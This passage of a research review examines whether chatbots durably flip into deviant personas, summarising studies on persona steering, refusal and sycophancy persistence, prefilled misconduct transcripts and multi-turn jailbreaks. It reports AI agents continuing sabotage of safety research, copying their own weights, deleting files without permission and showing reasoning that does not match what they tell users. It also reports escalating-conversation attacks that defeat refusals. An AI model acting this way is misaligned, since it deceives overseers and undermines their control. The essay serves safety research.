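The log-odds rise or fall in a straight line with N^(1−α), so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Anil and colleagues had earlier filled prompts with harmful examples and found a similar dose-response curve, which was flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

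N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the table, the crossover comes at (6 / 1.5)² = 16 examples. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds would halve the gap from 6 to 3 and lower the crossover to (3 / 1.5)² = 4 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossovers. The crossover correlation was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula fit the 70-billion-parameter model equally well, but that model changed sooner, after only a few examples.

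These correlations are slightly weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The held-out data came from the same personas and context lengths as the rest, so the formula wasn't tested on new characters or longer conversations. Any two curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 at about the same place will also correlate well. Under very strong steering, the formula no longer predicted the answers, which moved towards fifty-fifty.

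Still, the experiment supports an important part of Nardo's picture. A character with a starting weight well below 1 per cent can come to dominate a chatbot's answers, and the change can come with little warning. In the table, four examples move the model halfway to the crossover in log-odds but raise the probability to only 5 per cent, so an observer might conclude that the examples were having little effect.

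We can't tell from these curves how any one conversation shifts from the assistant to the psychopath. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. If each conversation switched at a single example, but at a different point each time, the average over 100 conversations would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

### One deviant answer among fifty

If one deviant act were decisive, the crossover would come at N = 1. The smaller models often needed many more examples, and even the largest needed a few.

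Another difficulty is that each further example adds less to the log-odds in the fitted formula, whereas with constant q and ε every deviant act adds the same amount. With the values in the table, the first example adds 1.5 and the sixteenth adds only 0.19. The first example adds the most, which fits Nardo's argument, but it covers just a quarter of the distance to the crossover. Many later examples have to supply the rest.

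A supporter of Nardo could answer that these are mild deviations, and that the questionnaires contain nothing like joining the breakfast rebellion.

A larger gap in the evidence is that all the examples in each prompt matched the persona, so Bigelow and colleagues did not measure the effect of one deviant answer after fifty compliant ones, or of fifty compliant answers after a deviant one. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations? (2026)* does combine examples of a model complying with harmless requests and with harmful ones in the same prompt.

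The derivation of the formula does imply something about mixed contexts. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a character's log-likelihood falls by the same amount for each answer that doesn't fit it. If D answers fit the persona and C answers don't, the evidence term becomes

γN^(−α) × (D − C), where N = D + C.

Each compliant answer therefore cancels one deviant answer. With the values in the table, adding one deviant answer to fifty compliant ones multiplies the persona's odds by about 1.4, compared with 100 in the earlier worked example. If answers also cancelled this way in real conversations, there would be no asymmetry and (c) would be false. The experiment gives no evidence that they do, because C was always zero.

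Nardo's asymmetry depends on a character who usually behaves like the assistant, and the questionnaires also leave this character out. Their psychopath answers as a psychopath every time, so q, in the earlier notation, is close to 1. A compliant answer is then as strong a sign of the assistant as a deviant answer is of the psychopath. A test for the asymmetry would need examples from a psychopath who usually gives the assistant's answers.

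### Reading the character from inside the network

If a model holds something like a belief about who is speaking, that belief may be detectable in the network's internal activity. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such a belief using personas from the same collection. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements that one persona would make, followed by "Another statement about myself:", and recorded the activity at that point.

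The researchers had already used other statements to compute a task vector for each of three personas, which is the average direction in which that persona shifts the activity. They then described the recorded activity as a blend of the three vectors, with shares that add up to 1. The persona's share rose from one third with no statements in the context to 0.95 with 128 statements, when the other two shares were near zero.

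The case for calling these shares beliefs comes mostly from much smaller networks, which Yan and colleagues trained on tasks such as predicting the rolls of loaded dice. These tasks have correct Bayesian probabilities that can be calculated, and the shares inside the networks followed them closely. When the researchers overwrote the shares, the predictions moved towards the mixture that the new shares implied. They had no correct probabilities to compare the persona shares with, so they call the persona result qualitative, and they have not yet tried overwriting those shares.

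The method compares the text with three questionnaire personas, none of which is the ordinary assistant. A share of 0.95 therefore indicates which of the three the text resembles most, but doesn't measure how much of the assistant remains. When their training was varied enough, the small networks also learned to handle tasks unlike any they had trained on, and their activity on those tasks was almost perpendicular to the task vectors. If chatbots can produce unfamiliar characters in a similar way, an average over known characters doesn't fully describe them.

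*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona (2026)* provides evidence closer to the case of the assistant character. It measures how probable a model rates text that it wrote earlier while playing a role. If the prompt describes the role, the text is fairly probable from the first token. With a plain prompt, the opening tokens are much less probable, but the difference fades over the next several dozen. The paper speculatively interprets this as belief moving from the Assistant to the role. Several dozen tokens is about the length of a short chat reply, so on this reading one reply could shift much of the model's belief, as (b) requires. But the difference would fade in the same way if the model were only adapting to the role's vocabulary.

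That alternative is serious because language models are good at copying. They contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If the context is full of a psychopath's answers, these circuits could copy from them without the model holding any belief about psychopaths.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. Unlike the persona experiments, theirs included contexts with evidence for both sides. They arranged sixteen unrelated words in a grid or a ring and had Llama-3.1-8B continue "walks", lists in which each word is a neighbour of the one before it. They fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as Bigelow and colleagues, then mixed stretches of grid and ring walks in one context.

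The model settled on the grid later when there was more ring text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign of competing beliefs, although a copying circuit would also be slower with less grid text to copy. Their other results are harder to explain by copying. When there were equal amounts of grid and ring text, the network's activity contained maps of both the grid and the ring at the same time, in separate directions. When the researchers transplanted activity from a grid context into a ring context, the model favoured neighbours in the grid, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring text. They conclude that inference and copying both operate.

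If the same is true of conversations, Sydney's long hostile stretches could have had both causes. The two maps also give slight reason to think re-entry is possible, since strong evidence for one structure did not erase the other from the network.

### Do predictions drift on average?

The limit on how often a flip can happen came from the martingale property, which means that the average change in the characters' weights is zero while the chatbot writes its own text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property of this kind directly.

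Halfway through a drug trial, a company might ask a language model to predict the next patient's outcome. It could then ask the model to make up outcomes for several other patients before predicting that one again. The invented outcomes contain no new information, so although a single set may push the prediction up or down, the average prediction over many runs should match the original. If it doesn't, the model is treating outcomes it made up as new information.

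In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence for 25 or 100 more. They repeated this many times and checked whether the average stayed within the range a Bayesian reasoner would produce. They tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. Most passed over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version with written descriptions of patients.

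The order of coin tosses carries no information, and a Bayesian reasoner who knows this must have the martingale property. A model without that property therefore can't be doing exact Bayesian inference on such data. Falck and colleagues also point out that small departures from Bayesian inference add up over a long run, just as a constant risk of flipping does. They suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the older GPT-3. This matters here because every chatbot has had such training.

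For persona flips, the limit of w / c is therefore an idealisation. The matching test would let a chatbot talk for many turns and check whether the share of deviant replies changes. If q and ε are constant, that share should stay level when averaged over many conversations. In Hebbar's two-letter example it is 25 per cent on every turn, although in any one conversation the chance of a B soon moves away from that figure. A rising share would mean that long conversations are riskier than they would be in a fair game, and a falling share that they are safer. Falck and colleagues tested coins, numbers and patients, so we can't tell from their results which to expect.

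Drift in a conversation need not be a mistake, either. A reader on the first page of a thriller should expect more crime by page two hundred. A model that had learned this pattern from novels would predict more deviant acts as a story went on, and its predictions could still be perfectly Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test but argue that the size of the failure is what matters. Models often change their predictions when someone shuffles the examples, which an exact Bayesian reasoner would not do. But after 256 examples, the predictions of two Qwen models were only 0.011 to 0.039 bits worse than the Bayesian ones. A gap of 0.02 bits per prediction adds up to 2 bits over a hundred predictions, so the model would give the whole sequence about a quarter of the probability that the Bayesian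 reasoner gives it.

This is reassuring about ordinary events but has little relevance to rare ones, because the figure is an average. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand times hardly affects it, even if the model handles that outcome very badly. Chlon and colleagues also mixed every prediction with 1 per cent of a uniform guess when computing these scores, so neither side of a coin ever had a probability below half a per cent. In Nardo's argument, the rule-follower commits deviant acts much less often than that.

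In a later test using ordinary questions, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026, *From Drift to Coherence*) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

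The early drift lowered accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 78 per cent, when the model answered once, to 50 per cent, when the researchers used its run of repeated answers. Starting the run with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. Falck and colleagues found the reverse, with drift in long runs rather than short ones, but their models started with 50 real observations and Kim's started with none. In both cases, the models behaved best when they had a fair sample of evidence and had not yet added much of their own.

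### When the evidence changes sides

Claim (c) is about what happens when good behaviour follows bad. Some experiments have reversed the evidence partway through a context, but they used sums and coins rather than characters.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to infer a mathematical rule from examples, then showed them up to 20 examples of a linear rule followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one. The more linear examples the networks saw, the worse their quadratic predictions were. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the last. Recovery was slow, but there was no sign of a point beyond which it became impossible. During training, the networks had never seen a rule change partway through a sequence, whereas a language model has read many stories in which people change.

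In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a wider study, this time of full-sized language models, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models hold a belief. They distinguish what a model predicts from the weight behind the prediction, which they express as an equivalent number of new observations. A Bayesian reasoner with no prior preference would give a record of 64 coin tosses the same weight as 64 new tosses. Li and colleagues showed nine models such records, added sixteen new tosses that favored one side or the other, and calculated the weight from how far the models' estimates moved.

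The records carried only as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, with no improvement from the smallest model (8 billion parameters) to the largest (397 billion). New evidence overturned old evidence more easily than Bayes' rule allows. If models treated characters as they treat coins, they would recover from a run of bad replies faster than the earlier arithmetic predicts, and a long record of good behaviour would give less protection.

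The form of the evidence also mattered. A one-line summary of the same counts counted as much as 9 to 151 tosses, depending on the model and the question. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote out the counts, and 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out the weight of evidence afresh from the text each time instead of keeping a running tally. If so, a transcript of fifty compliant replies may carry a very different weight from a note that the assistant has behaved well fifty times. The earlier calculations gave each act a fixed likelihood ratio, regardless of how it was recorded.

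Li and colleagues also planted a belief without adding any text, by steering the model's internal activity once at the end of a record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this changed the prediction as much as real evidence would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed at least 88 per cent of the effect in one model and 76 per cent in the other, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. In a third model, with 27 billion parameters and a different design, the planted belief held about as well as one formed from evidence. So a complete change in what a model predicts may be easy or hard to undo, and the model's next answer won't show which. Unlike this steering, a deviant reply stays in the conversation, where the model can read it again on every later turn.

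Models do retain some beliefs from earlier conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery (2026)* describes multiple-choice tests in which earlier conversation had pressed a false answer on the model. After the researchers shuffled and relabelled the options, the model still chose that answer 55 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 60 per cent on another. It chose the old letter only about as often as chance would predict, so it was following the content of the answer rather than the label.

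## After one deviation, how likely is the next?

As a statement about behaviour, claim (c) predicts that a chatbot which has broken its rules once will keep breaking them with probability 1. We can test this by counting how often one deviant reply follows another, without knowing what the model believes about its own character. The count would miss a chatbot that had only been pretending to be good and went back to behaving well after it was exposed, but the hostile chatbots Nardo had in mind did not do that.

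### Twenty turns of similar questions

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) made this count for three behaviours: refusing to answer, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and hallucination, which here means any wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns with each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on each of six sets of questions. Within a conversation, each question resembled the one before it. A program labelled the replies, mostly by looking for stock phrases such as "I can't", and a manual check of 900 replies found 6.5 per cent of the labels wrong.

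The researchers then treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which the latest reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The table gives their results, averaged over the three models. If a behaviour repeats with probability p on each turn, it lasts 1 / (1 − p) turns on average, which gives the last two columns.

| Behaviour and questions | Chance after a reply that showed it | Chance after a reply that didn't | Average run with it | Average run without it |
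|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 10 turns | 3 turns |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 9 turns | 3 turns |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 55% | 23% | 2 turns | 4 turns |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 25% | 11% | 1.3 turns | 9 turns |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 4 turns | 1.6 turns |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.8 turns | 3 turns |

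Agreeing with a confident user who is wrong is a clear example of bad behaviour. One such reply raises the chance of another on the next turn from 11 to 25 per cent, which supports a mild form of claim (b). But three times out of four, the model doesn't do it again on the next turn, which is inconsistent with claim (c).

The refusal rows need more care because an assistant should refuse most of the questions in those two sets, so answering is usually the deviation. Refusing lasts ten turns, while answering lasts three. This looks like the Waluigi effect in reverse, with good behaviour harder to leave than bad.

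### Is one direction stickier than the other?

The contrast between ten turns and three mostly restates how often the models refused overall. A two-state chain has only two free numbers. One is the base rate r, the long-run share of replies that are refusals, and the other is the memory λ, which is the difference that the previous reply makes to the next one. In these terms,

P(refuse | just refused) = r + λ(1 − r),

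P(answer | just answered) = (1 − r) + λr.

Simhi and colleagues report the sum of these two probabilities, called the trace. λ is the trace minus 1. On SORRY-Bench, λ is 0.57 and r is about 0.77.

With the same base rate and no memory, a model would refuse on 77 per cent of turns regardless of what it had just done. Its refusals would come in runs of 4.3 turns on average, and its answers in runs of 1.3. Memory multiplies both lengths by 1 / (1 − λ), which is about 2.3 here, giving runs of about ten turns for refusals and three for answers. The factor is the same for both in any two-state chain.

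The study therefore can't show whether bad behaviour is more persistent than good behaviour in the sense that matters to Nardo. Testing this would require longer histories, for example to compare the effect of one harmful answer after five refusals with that of one refusal after five harmful answers.

The experiment's design partly explains the base rate. Simhi and colleagues began every refusal conversation with a scripted exchange in which the assistant replies "I refuse to answer that question." In the other four sets, the scripted opening showed the assistant behaving well, so only the refusal conversations began with an example of the behaviour under study.

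The figures are evidence against an absorbing state, which needs a self-transition probability of exactly 1. At 0.90, about a third of refusing models would refuse on every one of the next ten turns. The effect of any one reply also shrinks by a factor of λ each turn. With λ at 0.57, a refusal raises the chance of refusing by 57 percentage points on the next turn, 32 on the second, 6 on the fifth and less than half a point on the tenth. When the user is confident but wrong, λ is 0.14, and the effect falls to 2 points by the second turn.

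### The history or the questions?

A model's refusals can cluster even when no reply influences the next. Suppose a model always refuses questions about weapons and always answers questions about dieting. If a conversation contains ten weapons questions and then ten dieting questions, all ten refusals will come in a row. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, so some of the persistence they measured must come from the questions.

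They ran two further tests that help separate the causes. In one, they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing. In the other, which they ran only on Llama, they compared replies to the *same* question in conversations where the preceding reply had shown the behaviour and conversations where it hadn't. The table gives the memory λ in each case.

| Behaviour and questions | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question, different history (Llama only) |
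|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The two rows of the published table for the same-question test seem to be swapped. In the four sets on sycophancy and hallucination, the table's probability of repeating a behaviour is close to the main results' probability of repeating its absence, and vice versa. A swap wouldn't affect λ, which depends only on the sum of the two probabilities.

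Simhi and colleagues read the shuffled results as a sign that carry-over disappears when a conversation loses coherence. They may be right, in which case changing the subject would be an easy way to stop a chatbot from continuing to deviate. But shuffling also breaks up runs of similar questions, which would lower λ even if the model's earlier answers had no effect on its later ones.

The same-question test is the better measure, and it suggests that the questions account for most of the stickiness of refusal. When the question stays the same, refusal is no longer unusually sticky, and on Do-Not-Answer it is barely stickier than hallucination. Llama responded the same way every time to 84 to 90 per cent of the refusal questions it was asked in several conversations. The remaining effect of history is small. It fits claim (b), at least for sycophancy, but is far too weak for (c).

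The latest reply mattered most. Simhi and colleagues found that a second or third consecutive instance of a behaviour made the next one only slightly more likely than a single instance did. These models seem closer to what Ben Thompson suspected of Bing, that it followed its most recent answer, than to the earlier Bayesian arithmetic, in which a deviation three turns back would count as much as one on the last turn. The weaker effect of older replies may again come partly from the questions, because adjacent questions are the most alike.

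Two larger commercial models gave similar results on the four sets that don't involve refusal. On the set where an unsure user is right, λ was 0.23 in GPT-5 and 0.40 in Claude Opus 4.5. On the other three, it was between −0.01 and 0.14 in both models. Simhi and colleagues left out the refusal sets because filters outside the model can also produce refusals. They didn't control for the similarity of the questions in these conversations either, so the true carry-over may be lower.

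### A trap inside the network?

Simhi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the persistence in the models' internal activity, and they describe the model as "geometrically trapped". They recorded the activity at the first token of each answer, averaged it separately for replies with and without a behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across all combinations of model and question set, a wider angle tended to go with a larger λ (rank correlation 0.78). When a model did switch, its activity turned through about 77 per cent of the full angle on average, as if it kept a trace of its earlier state.

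The shuffled conversations make this explanation hard to accept. Shuffling barely changed the angles (from 67 to 69 degrees for Llama on SORRY-Bench), but it reduced λ nearly to zero. A network can evidently move freely between two behaviours that lie far apart inside it. Simhi and colleagues note that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

### When refusal is the absorbing state

Refusal is only a partial measure of character. A courteous assistant and a hostile one can both decline a request, and a model that keeps writing "I can't help with that" may just be copying its last reply. Some answers in the refusal sets are also not deviations. For example, when asked what confidential precautions the company Bloomberg takes to secure its data, Qwen made general remarks about data security, which count as a failure to refuse.

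Still, some researchers hope that refusal will be permanent, as Nardo feared misbehaviour would be. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the writing of a single answer as a Markov chain and *assumes* that refusal is absorbing. Under this assumption, once the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", it can only end or go on refusing.

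They then try to prove that training can bring a model close to this ideal. Each training step raises the probability of staying in the refusal state, and the increases shrink by a constant factor each time. According to the theorem, enough steps will bring the probability within any chosen margin of 1. In their example, the probability starts at 0.7, and the formula gives 65 steps to get within 0.01 of 1.

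However, the formula doesn't cap the probability at 1. With the example's numbers, it exceeds 1 on the sixth step. Kao and colleagues acknowledge this and rescale the probabilities in their numerical experiments. The theorem amounts to the claim that refusal becomes nearly permanent if training keeps pushing towards it and nothing counteracts this. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that real training does this.

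The chain also covers only the tokens of one answer. A refusal is usually short and ends the answer, so the model has little opportunity to stop refusing. But over several turns, the models that Simhi and colleagues tested stopped refusing about one time in ten.

Kao and colleagues started from a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so little in that training makes a harmful answer stop once it is under way. Qi and colleagues proposed to fix this by training on answers that turn into refusals partway through. A single answer may therefore settle into one of two conditions that are hard to leave, depending largely on its opening words. But every new turn has new opening words, which give the model another chance to refuse. This would explain how a chatbot could seem stuck in the middle of a harmful reply and then behave as usual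 at the next question, as several of Nardo's readers reported of ChatGPT.

### Continuing from a record of misconduct

Wrong answers and flattery are much less serious than joining the breakfast rebellion. The closest evidence on serious misconduct comes from tests in which researchers give a model the transcript of an agent that has already misbehaved, present the earlier steps as the model's own, and see what it does next.

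In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, reads data without permission or copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the network) somewhere it shouldn't. They cut each transcript in its last quarter, just before another bad step, and had the model being tested write one response. Another model judged whether that response continued the misconduct.

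After one deviation, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, continued to deviate about 42 per cent of the time. The figure was about 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 per cent for GPT-5.2. A model's release date predicted the result better than its size did. If models could not recover after breaking their rules, all four figures would be close to 100 per cent.

The averages don't completely rule out (c). A rate of 24 per cent could mean that Sonnet 4.5 has about a one-in-four chance of continuing any transcript, in which case it would almost never continue five times in a row. Or it could mean that the model always continues a quarter of the transcripts and never continues the rest, and in that quarter it might never recover. One response per transcript isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

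Most models that stopped misbehaving did not mention their earlier misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged it most often, in about 48 per cent of transcripts, compared with 38 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 17 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and less than 10 per cent for most others. This matters for Nardo's argument because a pretender could also quietly go back to work, so resuming work without comment is weak evidence that the rule-follower has returned. Admitting the misconduct is much stronger evidence, because a pretender would strongly prefer not to do so.

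Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models would have misbehaved at the same point without the bad record, but a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers a comparison. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), models worked as research agents inside an imaginary AI company. None of them sabotaged the research when the record contained nothing wrong. When the record already contained the beginnings of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had continued it in 12 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's system card, a report that accompanied the model.

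A bad record makes misconduct more likely, as stated in (b), but it raises the rate only from about zero to a few per cent. Not all the remaining cases are recoveries, since a model can carry on with its task and leave the earlier sabotage in place.

Mythos Preview behaved like Nardo's pretender in one respect. In 65 per cent of the cases where it continued, its reasoning didn't match what it showed the user. For example, it reasoned about sabotage and then presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know the reason. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview's susceptibility to such transcripts as a fairly narrow weakness. UK AISI warns that all the models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, which may have made them behave better.

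Anthropic also studied the moment just before a deviation. It collected real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off before that step, and had models choose the next action again. Fewer than half of the new choices were destructive. If a destructive character had already taken control by then, we would expect it to make the same choice nearly every time, so in many of these sessions the deviation seems to have been partly due to chance.

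### Someone else's misconduct

A model may abandon misconduct more readily if it didn't commit it. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages in the misconduct transcripts, it correctly denied writing them 88 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian picture, the possibility that somebody inserted the line is another explanation for a deviant act, like the requested role in the croissant example, and it makes the opposite character less probable. The rates above may therefore overstate how readily a model would recover from its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues had no genuine misconduct by the same models for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often Opus 4.5 would also deny its own acts.

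One older result suggests that the difference could be large. As Wang and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported in 2025 that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. This is the best laboratory evidence that a deviation can persist. But Anthropic attributed the behavior to too much deference to the user, not to a hidden malicious character. In these cases, the model treated a past instance of itself as the user.

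In other experiments, models returned to normal without detecting that the record had been tampered with. Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether it was morally acceptable to wake a niece for school, and inserted an answer saying that it wasn't. When asked for a final answer, the model answered that it was acceptable and described the inserted answer as its own overthinking.

Researchers also wrote the beginning of Opus 4.5's reasoning for it, arguing for the option it normally rejects. On trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, the model returned to its usual view 49 per cent of the time. On questions about ethics and its own aims, it did so 87 per cent of the time, although its ability to detect the tampering on those questions was close to chance. By Nardo's argument, the graver departure should be harder to undo, but a partial line of reasoning is a much smaller deviation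 than a completed act.

The effect of a bad record also depends on what the user asks for next. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filled the context with the same risky financial advice, presented either as a log of an assistant's replies or as documents. With the log, 3.9 per cent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned, and the rate rose to 52.3 per cent when the researchers also asked the model to continue in the preceding style. With the documents, the same request raised the rate from zero to 68 per cent. The request had little effect without the bad advice, so the high rates depended on both.

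In the two-character arithmetic, a deviant line has the same likelihood ratio regardless of who the user is or what they ask for. Here the same lines had about thirteen times as much effect when the user invited more of them. A chatbot that stays hostile while its user keeps quarrelling, as Bing did with the *Avatar* tester, may be responding to the user's repeated invitations.

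## Do escalating conversations show a shift that only moves one way?

Some users begin with harmless questions and work up to one that the chatbot would have refused at the start. When this succeeds, people often describe it as a ratchet, meaning that each concession makes the next one easier and the chatbot takes none of them back. In Nardo's terms, each concession would permanently shift weight to the opposite character.

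But the same transcript could come about in at least four ways:

- The character has changed, and a less scrupulous one is now answering.
- The model is keeping its replies consistent with what it has already written.
- The request looks harmless in its new context.
- The user has had more attempts.

Only a change of character would be a persona flip.

### Many turns against one

Escalating conversations drew harmful answers from the models of 2024 and 2025 more often than single requests did. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues used a program to hold such conversations with Meta's Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, and it obtained a harmful answer in 64.2 per cent of them. The program succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time against a version that other researchers had hardened with a defence called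 circuit breakers, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent for single-message attempts on the same version. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), summarising other work, also reports that pressure over several turns defeats defences that hold against single requests.

Models from 2026 still produce unsafe replies in escalating conversations, at least on medical questions. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat, asks for help with medication, and then asks two follow-up questions. Every model received the same three messages, regardless of its replies. GPT-4o labelled a reply unsafe if it helped the plan along, for example by recommending a drug or a dose, and "leaky" if it revealed less usable information. Its labels matched two physicians' labels 94.3 per cent of the time in a sample of 400 conversations.

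The last column of the table gives the share of unsafe second replies that were followed by a safe third reply, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | First reply unsafe | Second reply unsafe | Third reply unsafe | Returned to safe after an unsafe second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 26% | 12% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 40% | 21% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 52% | 35% | 33% |
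| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 66% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 72% | 60% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 25% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 91% | 86% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | 83% | 83% | 4% |
| All eight | 26% | 63% | 53% | 20% |

Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61 per cent later contained an unsafe one. That figure isn't comparable with the 54.2 per cent for the hardened Llama, because nobody adapted the messages in these conversations to get past the models' refusals. Naming a drug is also a mild deviation. A sincere assistant that is too eager to help a sick person might well do it, so in the earlier arithmetic it is only weak evidence for an opposite character.

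### Concessions that models took back

The share of unsafe replies fell between the second and third replies in seven of the eight models and stayed level in the other. It could not have fallen if models never returned to safe replies after giving an unsafe one. The third question may have been less likely than the second to prompt an unsafe reply, but a strictly one-way shift would rule out a return even then.

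Even if the shift can be reversed, it might get harder to reverse with each unsafe reply. After a safe first reply and an unsafe second one, 26 per cent of conversations returned to safe on the third. After two unsafe replies in a row, only 9 per cent did. This gap fits that pattern, but it may mostly reflect differences between scenarios, as the persistence of refusals did, because some scenarios lead to unsafe replies more often than others.

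Conversations in which the model conceded and then recovered are more revealing. In 81 conversations, an unsafe first reply was followed by a safe second one. The third reply was unsafe in 12 of these, or 15 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of the 1,092 conversations in which both earlier replies were safe. The two groups contain different mixes of models. After adjusting for this, we would expect about 8 unsafe replies instead of 12 if the risk were the same as after two safe replies. The difference could be due to chance or harder scenarios. Either way, the risk is far below the 89 per cent seen immediately after an unsafe first reply. A safe second reply was a good sign that the third would be safe too, which we would not expect if the first concession had permanently installed a different character.

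Jamil and Schmitt point out that users have already received the unsafe advice even if the model later recovers, so they also report the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which was 72 per cent. This share can't fall as conversations get longer, so a rise in it is not evidence that the model itself can't shift back.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) similarly estimates AI agents' chances of moving between levels of risk, using 2,375 steps from 285 records of agents at work. Agents at the lowest level had a 54 per cent chance of staying there on the next step, and agents that had reached the "violated" level never left it. But the levels depend partly on how much data an agent has exposed, and exposure only accumulates. An agent that leaks a file and then behaves perfectly has still leaked the file, so the permanence of the "violated" level doesn't show that the agent's conduct can't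 recover.

### Fifty replies under pressure

Three turns are too few to show what happens under sustained pressure. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, extended conversations to 51 replies. They tested three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B) on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every message safe or unsafe.

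Across the six combinations of model and request, 85 to 100 per cent of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38 to 61 per cent by the sixth reply and 15 to 44 per cent by the fifty-first.

This is the best evidence for something like a ratchet, since the decline continued for as long as the researchers watched. But it slowed a great deal. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 90 to 46 per cent over the first five steps and then only to 28 per cent over the next forty-five. If each conversation had a constant risk of flipping and never flipped back, the early decline would imply a risk of about 13 per cent per reply, and only about 0.1 per cent of conversations would be safe by the end, rather than the observed 28 per cent.

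One possible reason is that some conversations return to safe replies. Another is that conversations that have stayed safe for a while are less likely to turn unsafe, as leogao argued about Nardo's chatbot. The published shares aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The simulated user's messages became milder, and the classifier rated a growing share of them safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, still present in the context window, encourage later ones. They don't claim to have isolated this cause, and they note that a mildly worded message can still pursue the same goal by referring back to earlier turns. The classifier's judgement of a late reply may also depend on the hostile conversation around it.

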